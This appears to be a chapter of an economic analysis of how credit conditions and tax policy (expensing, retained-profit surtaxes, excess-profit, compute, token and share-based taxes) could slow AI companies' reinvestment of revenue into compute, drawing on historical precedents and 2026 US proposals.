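Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied American companies in seven high-tech industries, including software, drugs and electronic components, from 1990 to 2004. They called a company young for its first 15 years in a large database of listed companies' accounts, and mature after that. Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, reports that on average these young companies spent 19.4 percent of their assets on research each year and the mature ones 9.8 percent. The young companies also raised an average of 26.8 percent of their assets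 a year by selling shares, more than they spent on research, while the mature ones raised very little this way.

The equation predicts each company's research spending from its spending the year before, its sales, its cash flow and its share sales. It has to include the previous year's spending because companies change research budgets slowly. They have spent years training their researchers and don't like to fire them. If a lack of money never limited research, cash flow and share sales would add nothing to the prediction.

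Neither had a significant effect at mature companies, but both mattered at young ones, and the effects there were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s research boom.

Martinsson repeated the exercise on about 700 companies in ten European countries. At the height of the boom, newly listed British companies raised about as much from selling shares in a year as their total assets were worth at the start of that year. By 2001 the figure had fallen to 41 percent of their assets. Their research spending rose and fell with these share sales, as in the United States. For newly listed companies in continental Europe, the figure peaked at 70 percent and fell to 9 percent. But their research spending followed only their cash flow, so more money from investors does not always lead to more research. Martinsson thinks research spending differed in this way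 because Britain and the United States rely more on stock markets, and continental Europe on banks.

Cincera, Ravet and Veugelers (2015), in *The sensitivity of R&D investments to cash flows*, found the same age difference in later data on the world's largest research spenders, and it was strongest for young European companies.

Anthropic counts as a young company by the American definition because it listed its shares only in November 2026. But its research budget goes mostly to compute ordered years ahead, whereas the companies of the 1990s spent theirs mainly on salaries. If investors withdrew, Anthropic would save little at first by running fewer experiments, since it would still owe rent on the chips. It could move the chips from research to serving customers, which brings in money sooner. That would protect revenue but set back the next model, so the loop would slow only after a delay.

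### The dispute over cash-flow studies

Research spending and cash flow could also rise together because a company whose products suddenly sell well has both more cash and more reason to invest. Economists have argued for decades about how much these studies prove.

The argument began in 1988 with *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen. They held that a company's own money is cheaper than outside money, so companies that struggle to raise funds should invest more when their cash flow rises. To test this, they sorted 422 American manufacturers by the share of profit they paid out as dividends between 1970 and 1984. Among the 49 companies that paid out the least, presumably because they needed the cash, investment responded much more strongly to cash flow.

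In 1997 Kaplan and Zingales re-examined those 49 companies, using their annual reports, in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*. They doubted a company's ability to raise more money in only 15 percent of cases, counting each company in each year as one case. Nearly 40 percent of the companies could have invested more in every year. One of them was Hewlett-Packard, which told its shareholders in 1982 that relying on its own funds had never held back its growth. Investment followed cash flow more closely at the companies with the easiest access to money than at the others.

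They also showed with a simple model why this can happen. A company pays for investment with its own cash first and then with outside money, which gets more expensive the more it raises. If the company receives one more dollar of its own, its investment rises by:

c ÷ (c + f)

Here c is how fast outside money gets more expensive as the company raises more, and f is how fast the return on investment falls as the company invests more. If c is 1 and f is 3, an extra dollar of cash raises investment by 25 cents. If f is only 1, it raises investment by 50 cents. Returns often fall steeply over the first few projects and more gently later, so f is smaller for a company that already invests a lot. An extra dollar can therefore raise investment more at a richer company than at a poorer one, even though the richer company is less short of money.

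Fazzari and his colleagues replied in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*. They argued that a company which expects trouble raising money will build up cash and leave some of its credit unused, so large reserves may be a sign of the very problem Kaplan and Zingales thought they ruled out. They added that managers have reasons to describe their finances favorably in annual reports. In a later version, *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* (2000), they argued that the model does not reflect how researchers use the method. Kaplan and Zingales held their position in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints* (2000).

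Both sides accept that a lack of money can hold back investment. They disagree about whether investment that responds strongly to cash flow shows which companies are being held back. Kaplan and Zingales are more convincing, since their formula needs no unusual assumptions. But the reply about reserves fits Anthropic well, because its large reserve could be mistaken for proof that money is no obstacle, when it needs that reserve because of its compute commitments.

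This criticism applies less to the 1990s research boom, because share sales rose and fell with stock market sentiment, and mature companies in the same industries serve as a comparison. It still applies somewhat, since investors turned against young internet companies partly because their prospects had got worse.

### The telecom crash

The closest precedent for supplier financing in AI comes from the American telecom industry. A 1996 law opened local telephone markets to competition, and dozens of new companies borrowed money to lay fibre-optic cable and install switches. Some of the money came from equipment makers. By 2000, Lucent had promised its customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and its Canadian rival Nortel had promised more than $3 billion.

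Demand for data was growing fast, but much more slowly than the builders believed. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, measured internet traffic and found that it was doubling about once a year. People in the industry repeated that it was doubling every 100 days, which would be a 12-fold increase each year.

Winstar, which sold wireless links to office buildings, is an example of what happened when a lender withdrew credit. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, mostly for equipment. As share prices fell in 2000, Winstar could no longer raise money elsewhere and became more dependent on Lucent, which was itself short of cash. In spring 2001 Lucent refused to lend a further $90 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks, and Lucent lost a customer as well as a borrower.

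The same thing happened across the industry. Investment by American telecom companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Lucent's revenue fell from $21.3 billion in its 2001 financial year to $8.5 billion in 2003, and Nortel's from $30 billion in 2000 to under $11 billion in 2002. A seller that lends to its customers can keep sales up for as long as it can afford the loans, but then its sales fall at the same time as its customers default.

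The cable stayed in the ground, but estimates at the time put the share in use below 5 percent, and buyers got the rest for very little. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea and overland network and reported $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, sold a controlling stake for $250 million. Companies such as Google later bought unused fibre cheaply, so the original investors had in effect paid for part of the growth of the next generation of companies.

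AI differs from the fibre boom in ways that make a crash less likely but also less useful to later buyers. Customers are using nearly all the chips, and Anthropic was paying high prices for more in the summer of 2026, whereas most of the fibre was idle from the start. The suppliers are also much richer than Lucent was. But chips don't last for decades as fibre does, so anyone buying assets cheaply after an AI crash would mainly get buildings and power connections.

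### Borrowing for AI in late 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) judged that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. It did not predict a crash, and it credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies' bond issues to more than double in 2026 and make up about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chip makers and data centre operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The cloud companies' debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees, now exceed $4 trillion, or about six years of the four largest companies'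 operating cash flow at the 2025 rate.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) forecast that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The 2026 report forecasts that borrowing will rise again in 2027.

Heavy borrowing slows itself to some extent. The Bank thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would raise the cost of mortgages, government debt and the next data centre.

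Lenders have already begun to separate strong borrowers from weak ones. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18 percent a year. Lenders financing Anthropic's chips accepted 5.75 percent, with a promise from Broadcom to protect them. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is more than $120 million a year. Faisal also reports that Citi and JPMorgan were seeking investors to take over some of their AI loans. He writes for a small news site, but the bond prices come from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers.

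### What regulators could limit

Bank regulators can make AI loans more expensive by requiring banks to fund more of each loan with shareholders' money, known as capital, and less with deposits. Suppose a bank has to hold capital equal to 13 percent of a £1 billion loan, or £130 million. If the regulator decided that AI loans were one and a half times as risky, the bank would need £195 million. If shareholders expect 12 percent a year and deposits cost 4 percent, replacing £65 million of deposits with capital would cost the bank an extra £5.2 million a year, so it would have to charge about half a percentage point more interest. (The figures other than the 13 percent are invented.) That would hardly deter a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

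The Bank of England has been easing its general capital requirements. On the day of the November warning, it set out plans for lower capital floors, with 13 percent as the benchmark for major banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Its policy committee had left a separate buffer at 2 percent, Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports. The committee can raise this buffer when lending grows too fast, but a rise would affect British mortgages and small businesses as well as AI.

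A limit on risky loans can also shift them to lenders it doesn't cover. In 2013 American regulators told banks to be wary of lending to companies with debts above about six times their yearly earnings. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that banks cut back and lenders outside the guidance took over much of the business, partly with money borrowed from banks. Two of the three agencies that issued the guidance withdrew it in 2025.

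Much of AI's debt isn't held by banks, because cloud companies sell bonds directly to insurers, pension funds and private credit funds. Regulators could do more by making companies disclose the leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt in their accounts. This wouldn't cap borrowing, but lenders who could see all of a company's obligations might charge higher interest.

### A squeeze that favors the strongest

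When credit tightens, the companies that depend on outside money have to cut spending first. In the earlier example of two AI companies, the smaller one needed 70 from investors to match the leader's spending of 140. If the investors withdraw, it can spend only the remaining 70. The table shows the following year.

| Returns exponent | Combined revenue if investors stay | Combined revenue if they withdraw | Leader's share if they withdraw |
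|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 488 | 384 | 64% |
| 1 | 560 | 420 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 643 | 462 | 70% |

The two companies split the market equally if the investors stay, but if they withdraw, the industry's revenue is 21 to 28 percent lower and the leader has about two-thirds of it. If the exponent is above 1, even a short credit squeeze can permanently determine which company leads.

The same thing happened in telecom. Many of the new companies that had relied on bonds and supplier loans failed, while the regional telephone companies, which had millions of paying customers, survived. In 2005 one of them, SBC, bought AT&T, and another, Verizon, agreed to buy MCI, the former WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in American history.

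In late 2026, OpenAI is more exposed to a funding squeeze than Anthropic. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss would be about $44 billion a year, and investors have to cover most of that. Anthropic raised its money before any squeeze and holds more than $200 billion, enough to pay about three years of compute commitments at the first year's rate. A longer squeeze would be dangerous for Anthropic too, because its payments rise steeply after the first year.

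Google would be safer than either of them, because it could fund itself from its advertising profits and wait for chips and researchers to get cheaper. A credit squeeze may be its best chance to win back the market share it lost when money was plentiful.

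## Slowing a loop through tax

Governments can also take money out of a reinvestment loop, but the ordinary tax on company profits may take nothing from a company that reinvests everything. The tax applies to revenue minus costs, so the amount owed depends largely on when the company can deduct what it spends on chips.

### Expensing

Suppose an AI company has revenue of 100 in a year. It spends 30 on wages, 30 on renting compute and 40 on buying chips, so it has no cash left at the end of the year. Under expensing, it deducts the whole cost of the chips from its taxable profit in the year it buys them. Under a five-year write-off, it deducts a fifth of the cost each year.

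| | Expensing | Five-year write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | −30 | −30 |
| Rented compute | −30 | −30 |
| Deduction for chips | −40 | −8 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 32 |
| Tax at 21 percent | 0 | 6.72 |

With the five-year write-off, the company owes 6.72 in tax but has already spent that money on chips. If it can't borrow the money, it can buy only about 33 of chips instead of 40, and its tax rises to about 7 because it has less to deduct.

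Expensing only delays the tax. The company that expenses its chips has nothing left to deduct for them later, while the other company deducts 8 in each of the next four years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the delay is worth 2.9 cents per dollar of chips. The effect on first-year cash is almost six times as large, at 16.8 cents.

The delay matters most to a company that is growing. If the company bought 40 of chips every year, then from the fifth year it would deduct 8 for each of five batches, or 40 in total, and owe no tax under either rule. If its revenue and spending grew by 40 percent a year, its deductions would never catch up with its spending, and it would keep owing about 3.6 in tax for every 100 of revenue. Ending expensing would therefore add the most tax, relative to revenue, to the fastest-growing loops.

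It would probably also hurt small companies more than large ones. The economists Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied the tax records of over 120,000 American companies during two periods when Congress allowed faster deductions. Investment in qualifying equipment rose by about 10 percent relative to other investment in 2001–04 and by 17 percent in 2008–10. Small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. Companies responded to immediate cash but not to later savings.

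### American rules since 2025

In July 2025 Congress made full expensing permanent, which lets companies immediately deduct the whole cost of equipment acquired after January 19 of that year. An earlier version was expiring, and the share companies could deduct at once had fallen to 40 percent. Chips and servers qualify, but data centre buildings must be written off over 39 years. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, calls on Congress to end the deduction for data centre equipment in *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*.

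The same law lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. From 2022 to 2024, they had to spread the deduction over five years and could take only a tenth of it in the first. If all the wages in the example went to researchers, the company would have had a taxable profit of 27 and a tax bill of 5.67 under the old rule, even if it immediately deducted the full cost of its chips. Companies still have to spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, which gives them a reason to keep research in the United States.

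OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal tax on profits because they are not profitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a list of options from a policy institute at Vanderbilt University. The companies that own the chips are profitable but pay far less than the official rate of 21 percent. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. Those four and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, only part of it from expensing.

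Paying staff in shares can also eliminate a company's tax bill. Facebook made about $1.1 billion of profit in the United States in 2012, the year it listed its shares, but owed no federal income tax because it deducted the value of the shares its employees received. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, may be able to do the same.

Anthropic gets little direct benefit from expensing, since it rents most of its compute and can deduct rent under any rule. It benefits through the cloud companies, which can charge lower rent when their chips cost less.

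### The surtax of 1936

The closest precedent for a tax aimed at reinvestment is the American surtax on undistributed profits. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed it in 1936, partly because rich people were leaving profits inside their companies, where they were taxed at 15 percent or less instead of at personal rates of up to 79 percent. Some of his advisers also disliked how big companies grew. Rexford Tugwell had argued that a company expanding out of its own profits never had to persuade investors that the expansion made sense. Jensen later made a similar argument about free cash flow.

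Roosevelt wanted the surtax to replace the ordinary tax on profits, but Congress kept both. The surtax rate depended on how much of the year's after-tax profit the company kept:

| Part of the profit that the company kept | Surtax rate |
|---|---|
| First 10 percent | 7% |
| Next 10 percent | 12% |
| Next 20 percent | 17% |
| Next 20 percent | 22% |
| The rest | 27% |

A company that kept all its profit paid an average surtax rate of 20.5 percent. In the example above, the company with the five-year write-off has 25.28 of paper profit left after ordinary tax, so it would owe another 5.18 in surtax, for a total tax of 11.9. With expensing, it has no taxable profit to keep and would owe no surtax. Reviving the 1936 tax would therefore not slow AI investment unless Congress also ended expensing.

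American dividends rose by more than half in 1936, although profits were rising too. Hubbard and Reiss (1989) found in *Corporate Payouts and the Tax Price of Corporate Retentions* that companies also avoided the tax by shifting expenses between years and recording revenue late. They concluded that managers placed a high value on keeping money in the company, and that any plan to make companies pay out free cash has to get managers to reveal how much there is.

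Calomiris and Hubbard (1995), in *Tax Policy, Internal Finance, and Investment*, used the surtax to find out which companies depended on their own profits. A company could avoid the tax by paying out a dollar and raising a new one from investors, so a company that kept the dollar and paid 27 cents of tax on it must have found outside money very expensive. They sorted companies by the surtax rate on the last dollar each one kept. Even after allowing for differences in investment opportunities, investment rose and fell with cash flow among companies with high rates but not among the others.

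This is better evidence than most cash-flow studies, because it relies on what companies paid to keep their money rather than what they told shareholders. It also suggests that the surtax fell most heavily on companies with no cheap substitute for their own profits. Business groups complained at the time that it fell hardest on small, growing companies. A large company could pay a dividend and replace the money by selling bonds.

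Nobody knows how much investment the surtax prevented. Business investment grew in 1936, then collapsed in the recession that began in 1937. Businesses blamed the surtax, but the government had also cut its spending and the Federal Reserve had tightened credit. Congress reduced the surtax to a token rate in 1938 and let it expire at the end of 1939.

American law still imposes a 20 percent tax on profits that a company keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments could easily show that it needs the money.

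### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea introduced a tax on idle corporate income in 2015, for three years. The government thought that large companies were hoarding cash, and it wanted them to invest it, raise wages or pay dividends, as International Tax Review's *Notable 2015 tax law amendments affecting foreign invested companies and foreign individuals* explains. Companies could choose between two formulas, and the one that suited heavy investors was:

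tax = 10 percent × (80 percent of income − investment − wage increases − dividends)

If a company had income of 100, invested 20, raised wages by 5 and paid dividends of 10, it subtracted that 35 from 80 percent of its income and owed 10 percent of the remaining 45, or 4.5. The AI company with the five-year write-off would owe nothing, because its income is 32 and the 40 it spent on chips exceeds 80 percent of that. So the Korean tax put no burden on a reinvestment loop, and it gave a company with idle cash a reason to start one.

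Korean companies mostly raised their dividends. They had already begun to do so in 2014, before the tax took effect, and their investment did not rise afterwards and by one measure fell. A won of dividends reduced the tax as much as a won of investment did, and a company can raise a dividend more easily than it can find a good project. In 2018 the government replaced the tax with a version in which dividends no longer reduced the amount owed.

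Part of the rise in dividends came from a separate tax cut. Lee and Lee (2024) studied this cut, which lowered the tax that shareholders paid on dividends from companies that had greatly increased them. It covered the same three years, and the qualifying companies raised their dividends substantially without buying back fewer shares. Some of the effect attributed to the tax on idle income may therefore have come from this cut.

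Taiwan has taxed retained profits since 1998. The rate was 10 percent until it fell to 5 percent for profits earned from 2018. KPMG's *e-Tax alert* (2020) explains that the surtax is based on the profit in a company's accounts, minus dividends and a legally required reserve. Accounts spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, so expensing it for tax purposes doesn't reduce this profit. The AI company in the example would owe about 1.4 in surtax even if its ordinary tax were zero.

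Taiwan has since given up most of that effect on reinvestment. According to KPMG, companies can now also subtract profits they invest in their business.

The surtax also did less to push companies to pay dividends after Taiwan cut its ordinary company tax from 25 to 17 percent in 2010. Before the cut, a company that kept its profit paid 25 percent and then 10 percent of the remaining 75, or 32.5 percent in all. Its richest shareholders paid 40 percent on dividends, so keeping the profit saved them 7.5 points. After the cut, the company paid 25.3 percent and the saving rose to 14.7 points. *兩稅合一制下調降營利事業所得稅率與股利發放之研究*, a study of listed Taiwanese companies from 2007 to 2012, found that the cut gave companies room to pay out less.

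There is no good measure of how Taiwan's surtax affected investment. TSMC owed the full 10 percent during the years in which it overtook Intel, so the tax cannot have been much of an obstacle to a very profitable company.

Taxes on retained profits give a multinational a reason to hold profits in foreign subsidiaries. A government can weaken this incentive by taxing the worldwide profit the group reports to investors. Taxing this profit is easier for companies headquartered in the country than for foreign ones.

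### Excess profits taxes

In wartime, governments have often taxed only the profit they considered abnormal. They defined normal profit as either what the company had earned before the war or a fair return on the money invested in it. The table shows the main rules, which changed several times.

| Tax | Normal profit | Top rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1915–21 | Average of the best two of three pre-war years | 80% | About a quarter of tax revenue during the war |
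| United States, 1917–21 | 8 percent of invested capital, plus $3,000 (1918 rules) | 65%, or 80% for some profits in 1918 | $2.5 billion for 1918, almost four times as much as the ordinary company tax |
| United States, 1940–45 | 95 percent of average profit in 1936–39, or 5 to 8 percent of capital | 95% | Over a fifth of federal revenue at its peak |
| United States, 1950–53 | 85 percent of the average of the best three years in 1946–49, or 8 to 12 percent of capital | 30% | Roughly $2 billion a year |

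How much extra tax an AI company paid would depend almost entirely on how the law defined normal profit. Anthropic had no profits before 2026, so a rule based on past profit would treat all of its profit as excess. A rule that exempted profit up to 5 percent of capital would exempt about the first $11 billion each year, because Anthropic has raised more than $220 billion. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024. If that were the base year, nearly all of its profit would count as normal, and Google could spend it on AI without paying the extra tax.

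A rule based on past profits therefore favors established companies over new ones. In 1950, Congress addressed this by letting some smaller, fast-growing companies use their most recent profits as the base. Harvard economists Keith Butters and John Lintner had argued in 1945 that high taxes on profits hold back small, growing companies more than large ones, because small companies have fewer other sources of money.

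High rates also made spending cheap. When the tax took 90 percent of an extra dollar of profit, a company that spent the dollar on advertising gave up only 10 cents of after-tax profit. American companies advertised heavily in the Second World War, including some that had nothing to sell to the public.

For AI, the same incentive would apply to chips. Suppose a temporary tax takes 80 percent of excess profit and companies can expense their equipment. A company with large profits spends 100 on chips and deducts the cost, so it pays only 20 after tax. The chips bring in 110 after the tax has expired, when the ordinary rate of 21 percent applies, so the company keeps 87. This combination would speed up the loop at the richest companies but would not help a rival that had no profits to deduct the chips from.

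The wartime evidence on investment is of little use here. Governments rationed steel and machinery, and the American government paid for most of the new war factories itself. It also let companies write off approved factories over five years, so the high tax rates came with generous deductions.

If only one country imposed such a tax, companies could move profits out of it, for example by transferring the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. This was harder during the wars because most rich countries had similar taxes. A government can respond by taxing a share of a company's worldwide profit based on where its customers are, which the company can't easily change.

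### Proposals for AI

In 2026, American politicians proposed several taxes on AI. All of the sponsors are Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them.

| Sponsor | Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders | AI companies hand over half of their shares to a public fund, once | Introduced June 18, in committee |
| Senator Warner | No expensing for AI data centres | Introduced July 21 |
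| Representatives Casar, Foushee, Jacobs and Khanna | Tax on tokens or on AI sales | Introduced August 6, in committee |
| Senator Wyden | No expensing for new data centres, and a tax on data centre revenue | Staff paper, August 6 |
| Senator Kelly | Taxes on excess profits, AI use and digital advertising | Introduced September 24 |

Congress has passed none of these bills. They lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

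No sponsor's stated aim is to slow AI companies down, and Wyden's staff promise that their plan "will not end data center development". In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. The purpose matters because a tax meant to pay for retraining workers raises the most money if the loop keeps running, while a tax that slowed the loop would raise less each year. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) try to match particular harms with suitable taxes.

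### Taxes on compute

Warner's bill (the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*) and Wyden's plan would make compute more expensive. Losing expensing would add about 2.9 cents to the lasting cost of a dollar of chips, and the strain on cash would be greater at first.

*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by Senator Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, would add a tax on the revenue of data centre operators at "a low single-digit rate". If cloud companies had passed on all of a 3 percent tax, Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 would have risen by about $300 million, or 1.7 percent of its operating costs.

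Suppose the two measures together made compute 5 percent more expensive. In the one-company model with a returns exponent of 1, growth would fall from 40 percent a year to about 33 percent, unless investors made up the difference.

A simple tax on data centre revenue would fall on the rent Anthropic pays but not on Google, which pays itself nothing when it trains a model on its own chips. The staff would therefore estimate a minimum revenue for data centres whose owners also use them, based on costs plus a normal profit margin. The rule would cover operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also cover any data centre that sells over half of its services to a customer, such as Anthropic, that spends at least $2 billion a year.

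Small data centre operators would be exempt as long as they did not sell to the largest cloud companies. Small AI developers would be less protected, since many rent from those companies and would pay higher prices. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that taxes on computing hardware and taxes on AI software have different effects. A tax on hardware makes chips more expensive for universities and open-weight developers as well as for the leading developers.

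The Reason Foundation, which favors free markets, objects in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* that taxing compute would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. Data centres could also move. Wyden's staff leave the treatment of foreign data centres open, and suggest that America's lead in building them and barriers other than tax may keep companies from leaving. (They would tax data centres in space that serve American customers.)

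Anthropic's accounts provide a better reply, because they show that in the summer of 2026 the company paid far above the usual price for compute it could use immediately. A company in that position is unlikely to wait years for a foreign site with enough power just to save 5 percent. Moving becomes more attractive as the tax rises, and a tax high enough to stop the loop would probably push it abroad.

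American states have less room than the federal government to slow a loop through tax, because a company can choose a site in the next state much more easily than one in another country. Many states exempt data centres from sales tax, and ending the exemption would cost companies more than losing expensing would. A 6 percent sales tax adds 4.7 cents to the cost of each dollar of chips, after the federal deduction.

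### Taxes on tokens and sales

A token tax reduces the revenue that comes back from customers. Under the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill from Casar and his colleagues, a company would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its sales of AI services. Those sales would include some dealings with related companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these rates would apply while unemployment was at 5 percent or less and would increase as unemployment rose above that level.

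The amount based on tokens would be higher only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's sales. That could happen at a company that used its models heavily for its own work. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an outside summary, describes a tax on the tokens a company processes, with exceptions for some research. Rep. Greg Casar describes it as a tax on the tokens that companies sell. If internal tokens counted, the tax would also apply to the research loop.

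A tax of 3 percent of sales would have cost Anthropic about $509 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lowered its cost coverage from 97 percent to 94. OpenAI would have owed about $300 million despite making a large loss. The main difference from a tax on profits is that a company owes this tax even if it spends everything it earns.

If all of the tax came out of reinvestment, the company in the one-company model would reinvest 67 percent of its revenue instead of 70. With an exponent of 1, its growth would drop from 40 to 34 percent a year. With an exponent of 0.8, its revenue would level off about 16 percent lower than it would without the tax.

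The bill's rising rate matters because, in Davidson and colleagues' model of the whole economy, a tax has to take a growing share to prevent explosive growth instead of only delaying it. If AI put many people out of work, the bill would raise the rate without a new vote. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and the higher rate would then hit AI companies that had not caused it.

The bill targets big companies and treats open-weight models separately. Developers of open-weight models often sell nothing, so a company that used such a model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. This is fair to small developers but hard to enforce, because the tax office would have to find out why a company installed a piece of software.

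Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would tax AI use by the amount of data the AI generates. The tax lawyer Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of data. The size of an output is a poor measure of the computation used to produce it. A short mathematical proof can take hours of chip time and fit into 10 kilobytes, while a picture generated in seconds may be a hundred times as large.

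A fixed charge per unit would also hurt cheap rivals. At the average prices Menlo Ventures found, a charge of 7 cents per million tokens would raise the price of closed models by 10 percent and of open models by 54 percent. A percentage tax, like the one in Casar's bill, would leave the ratio between the two prices unchanged.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a general case for taxing tokens. A token tax gives companies less reason to move abroad than a compute tax does, because a government can charge it on sales to customers in its own country, wherever the chips are. A foreign seller without an office in the country may not pay. But large businesses account for most of the spending, and the government could make them pay the tax when they buy from abroad, as many countries already do with sales taxes.

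### Korinek and Lockwood on what to tax

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the fullest economic analysis of these options. Korinek and Lockwood start from the danger that AI will replace workers, whose wages supply most tax revenue. They recommend taxing consumption as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A shorter version, *The future of tax policy* (2026), distinguishes AI services that people buy for themselves from AI that businesses use to produce other things, and advises against taxing the second kind.

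For example, a law firm buys AI services to draft contracts for a car maker, and the car maker sells a car. A tax on every token raises the law firm's costs, then the car maker's, and finally the price of the car, so companies along the way use less AI than is efficient. A tax on the final price of the car raises money without changing how anyone makes it.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu reaches a similar conclusion for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes. He rejects special taxes on AI and prefers a broad shift toward taxing consumption.

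This advice would hardly slow the loop. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a 3 percent tax on the services people buy for themselves would take at most 0.6 percent of the company's revenue. Small and large rivals would pay the same rate, and nobody would gain by moving chips abroad. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a strength, because they want the economy to grow and the public to share in the result. Someone who thinks the loop itself is dangerous would want the distortion Korinek and Lockwood are trying to avoid.

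### Taxes on windfall profits

Korinek and Lockwood support high taxes on what economists call rent, meaning income above what an investor needs to make the investment worthwhile. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary by a group that favors land taxes, lists their examples as unimproved land, rights to radio frequencies and unique datasets. Nobody can make more land, so a tax on the income from it doesn't reduce the amount of land.

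Expensing can make a profits tax work in much the same way. If a company can immediately deduct the full cost of its chips from profits taxed at 21 percent, the government in effect pays 21 percent of that cost and later takes 21 percent of what the chips earn, like a partner with a 21 percent stake. An investment that was just worth making before the tax is still just worth making, and the tax collects money only from better ones. Norway taxes oil companies at 78 percent on roughly this principle, and it refunds the tax value of losses under the special oil tax, which makes up most of that rate.

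This works less well for AI. An oil field can't be moved out of a country, but a company can move the ownership of a model abroad. Companies also do the research because they expect to profit from a lead that lasts a few months, so a high tax on that profit could discourage it. A start-up without profits gets no benefit from a deduction unless the government refunds its losses, as Norway does.

Kelly's tax on "excess profits" would fall on AI companies' earnings after costs, so it would affect the reinvestment loop late. An AI company that spent all its revenue on compute and research would probably owe nothing. The tax on digital advertising would reduce the profits from older businesses that Google and Meta use to build data centres. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that Kelly's office did not say how much the taxes would raise.

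Korinek and Lockwood also assess windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. These have the same weakness, because a company decides for itself how much to reinvest before it has a profit to share.

### Public ownership

Sanders's bill would collect tax in shares instead of money. AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales would issue new shares to a public fund until it owned half of each company. The idea came from an article by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, which quotes a newspaper survey of AI taxes. The bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

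No cash would leave the company, so it could keep reinvesting all its revenue. The existing owners' share of the company would be halved, and the loop would slow only if investors then refused to supply new money. A tax that investors are sure won't be repeated doesn't reduce the return on their next investment. But they might reasonably doubt that a government that had taken half would never take more.

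The tax would burden small rivals more than its threshold suggests. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, new companies would owe the tax once they grew large enough. An investor hoping for a tenfold gain from a start-up would have to expect a fivefold one instead, and would ask for a larger stake from the start. A start-up, unlike Anthropic, could not live on its reserve until investors returned.

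The fund would pay dividends to the public, so it would be an owner that wants cash, like the Dodge brothers. Whether it could get that cash would depend on its votes. Its shares would carry voting rights under the bill, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) covers the release of the text. At Anthropic, though, half of the ordinary shares could not outvote the founders' special share unless the law overrode that arrangement.

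The bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Congress also requires some companies to separate their AI business from the rest, and delays the tax until they do. For a company like Google, separation would stop advertising profits from funding AI research, which could slow its loop more than the tax itself.

American law already makes it hard for a company to escape a tax by moving its headquarters abroad. It generally treats a company that moves through a merger as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80 percent of the merged company. But the law cannot stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

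### Taxing AI that reinvests for itself

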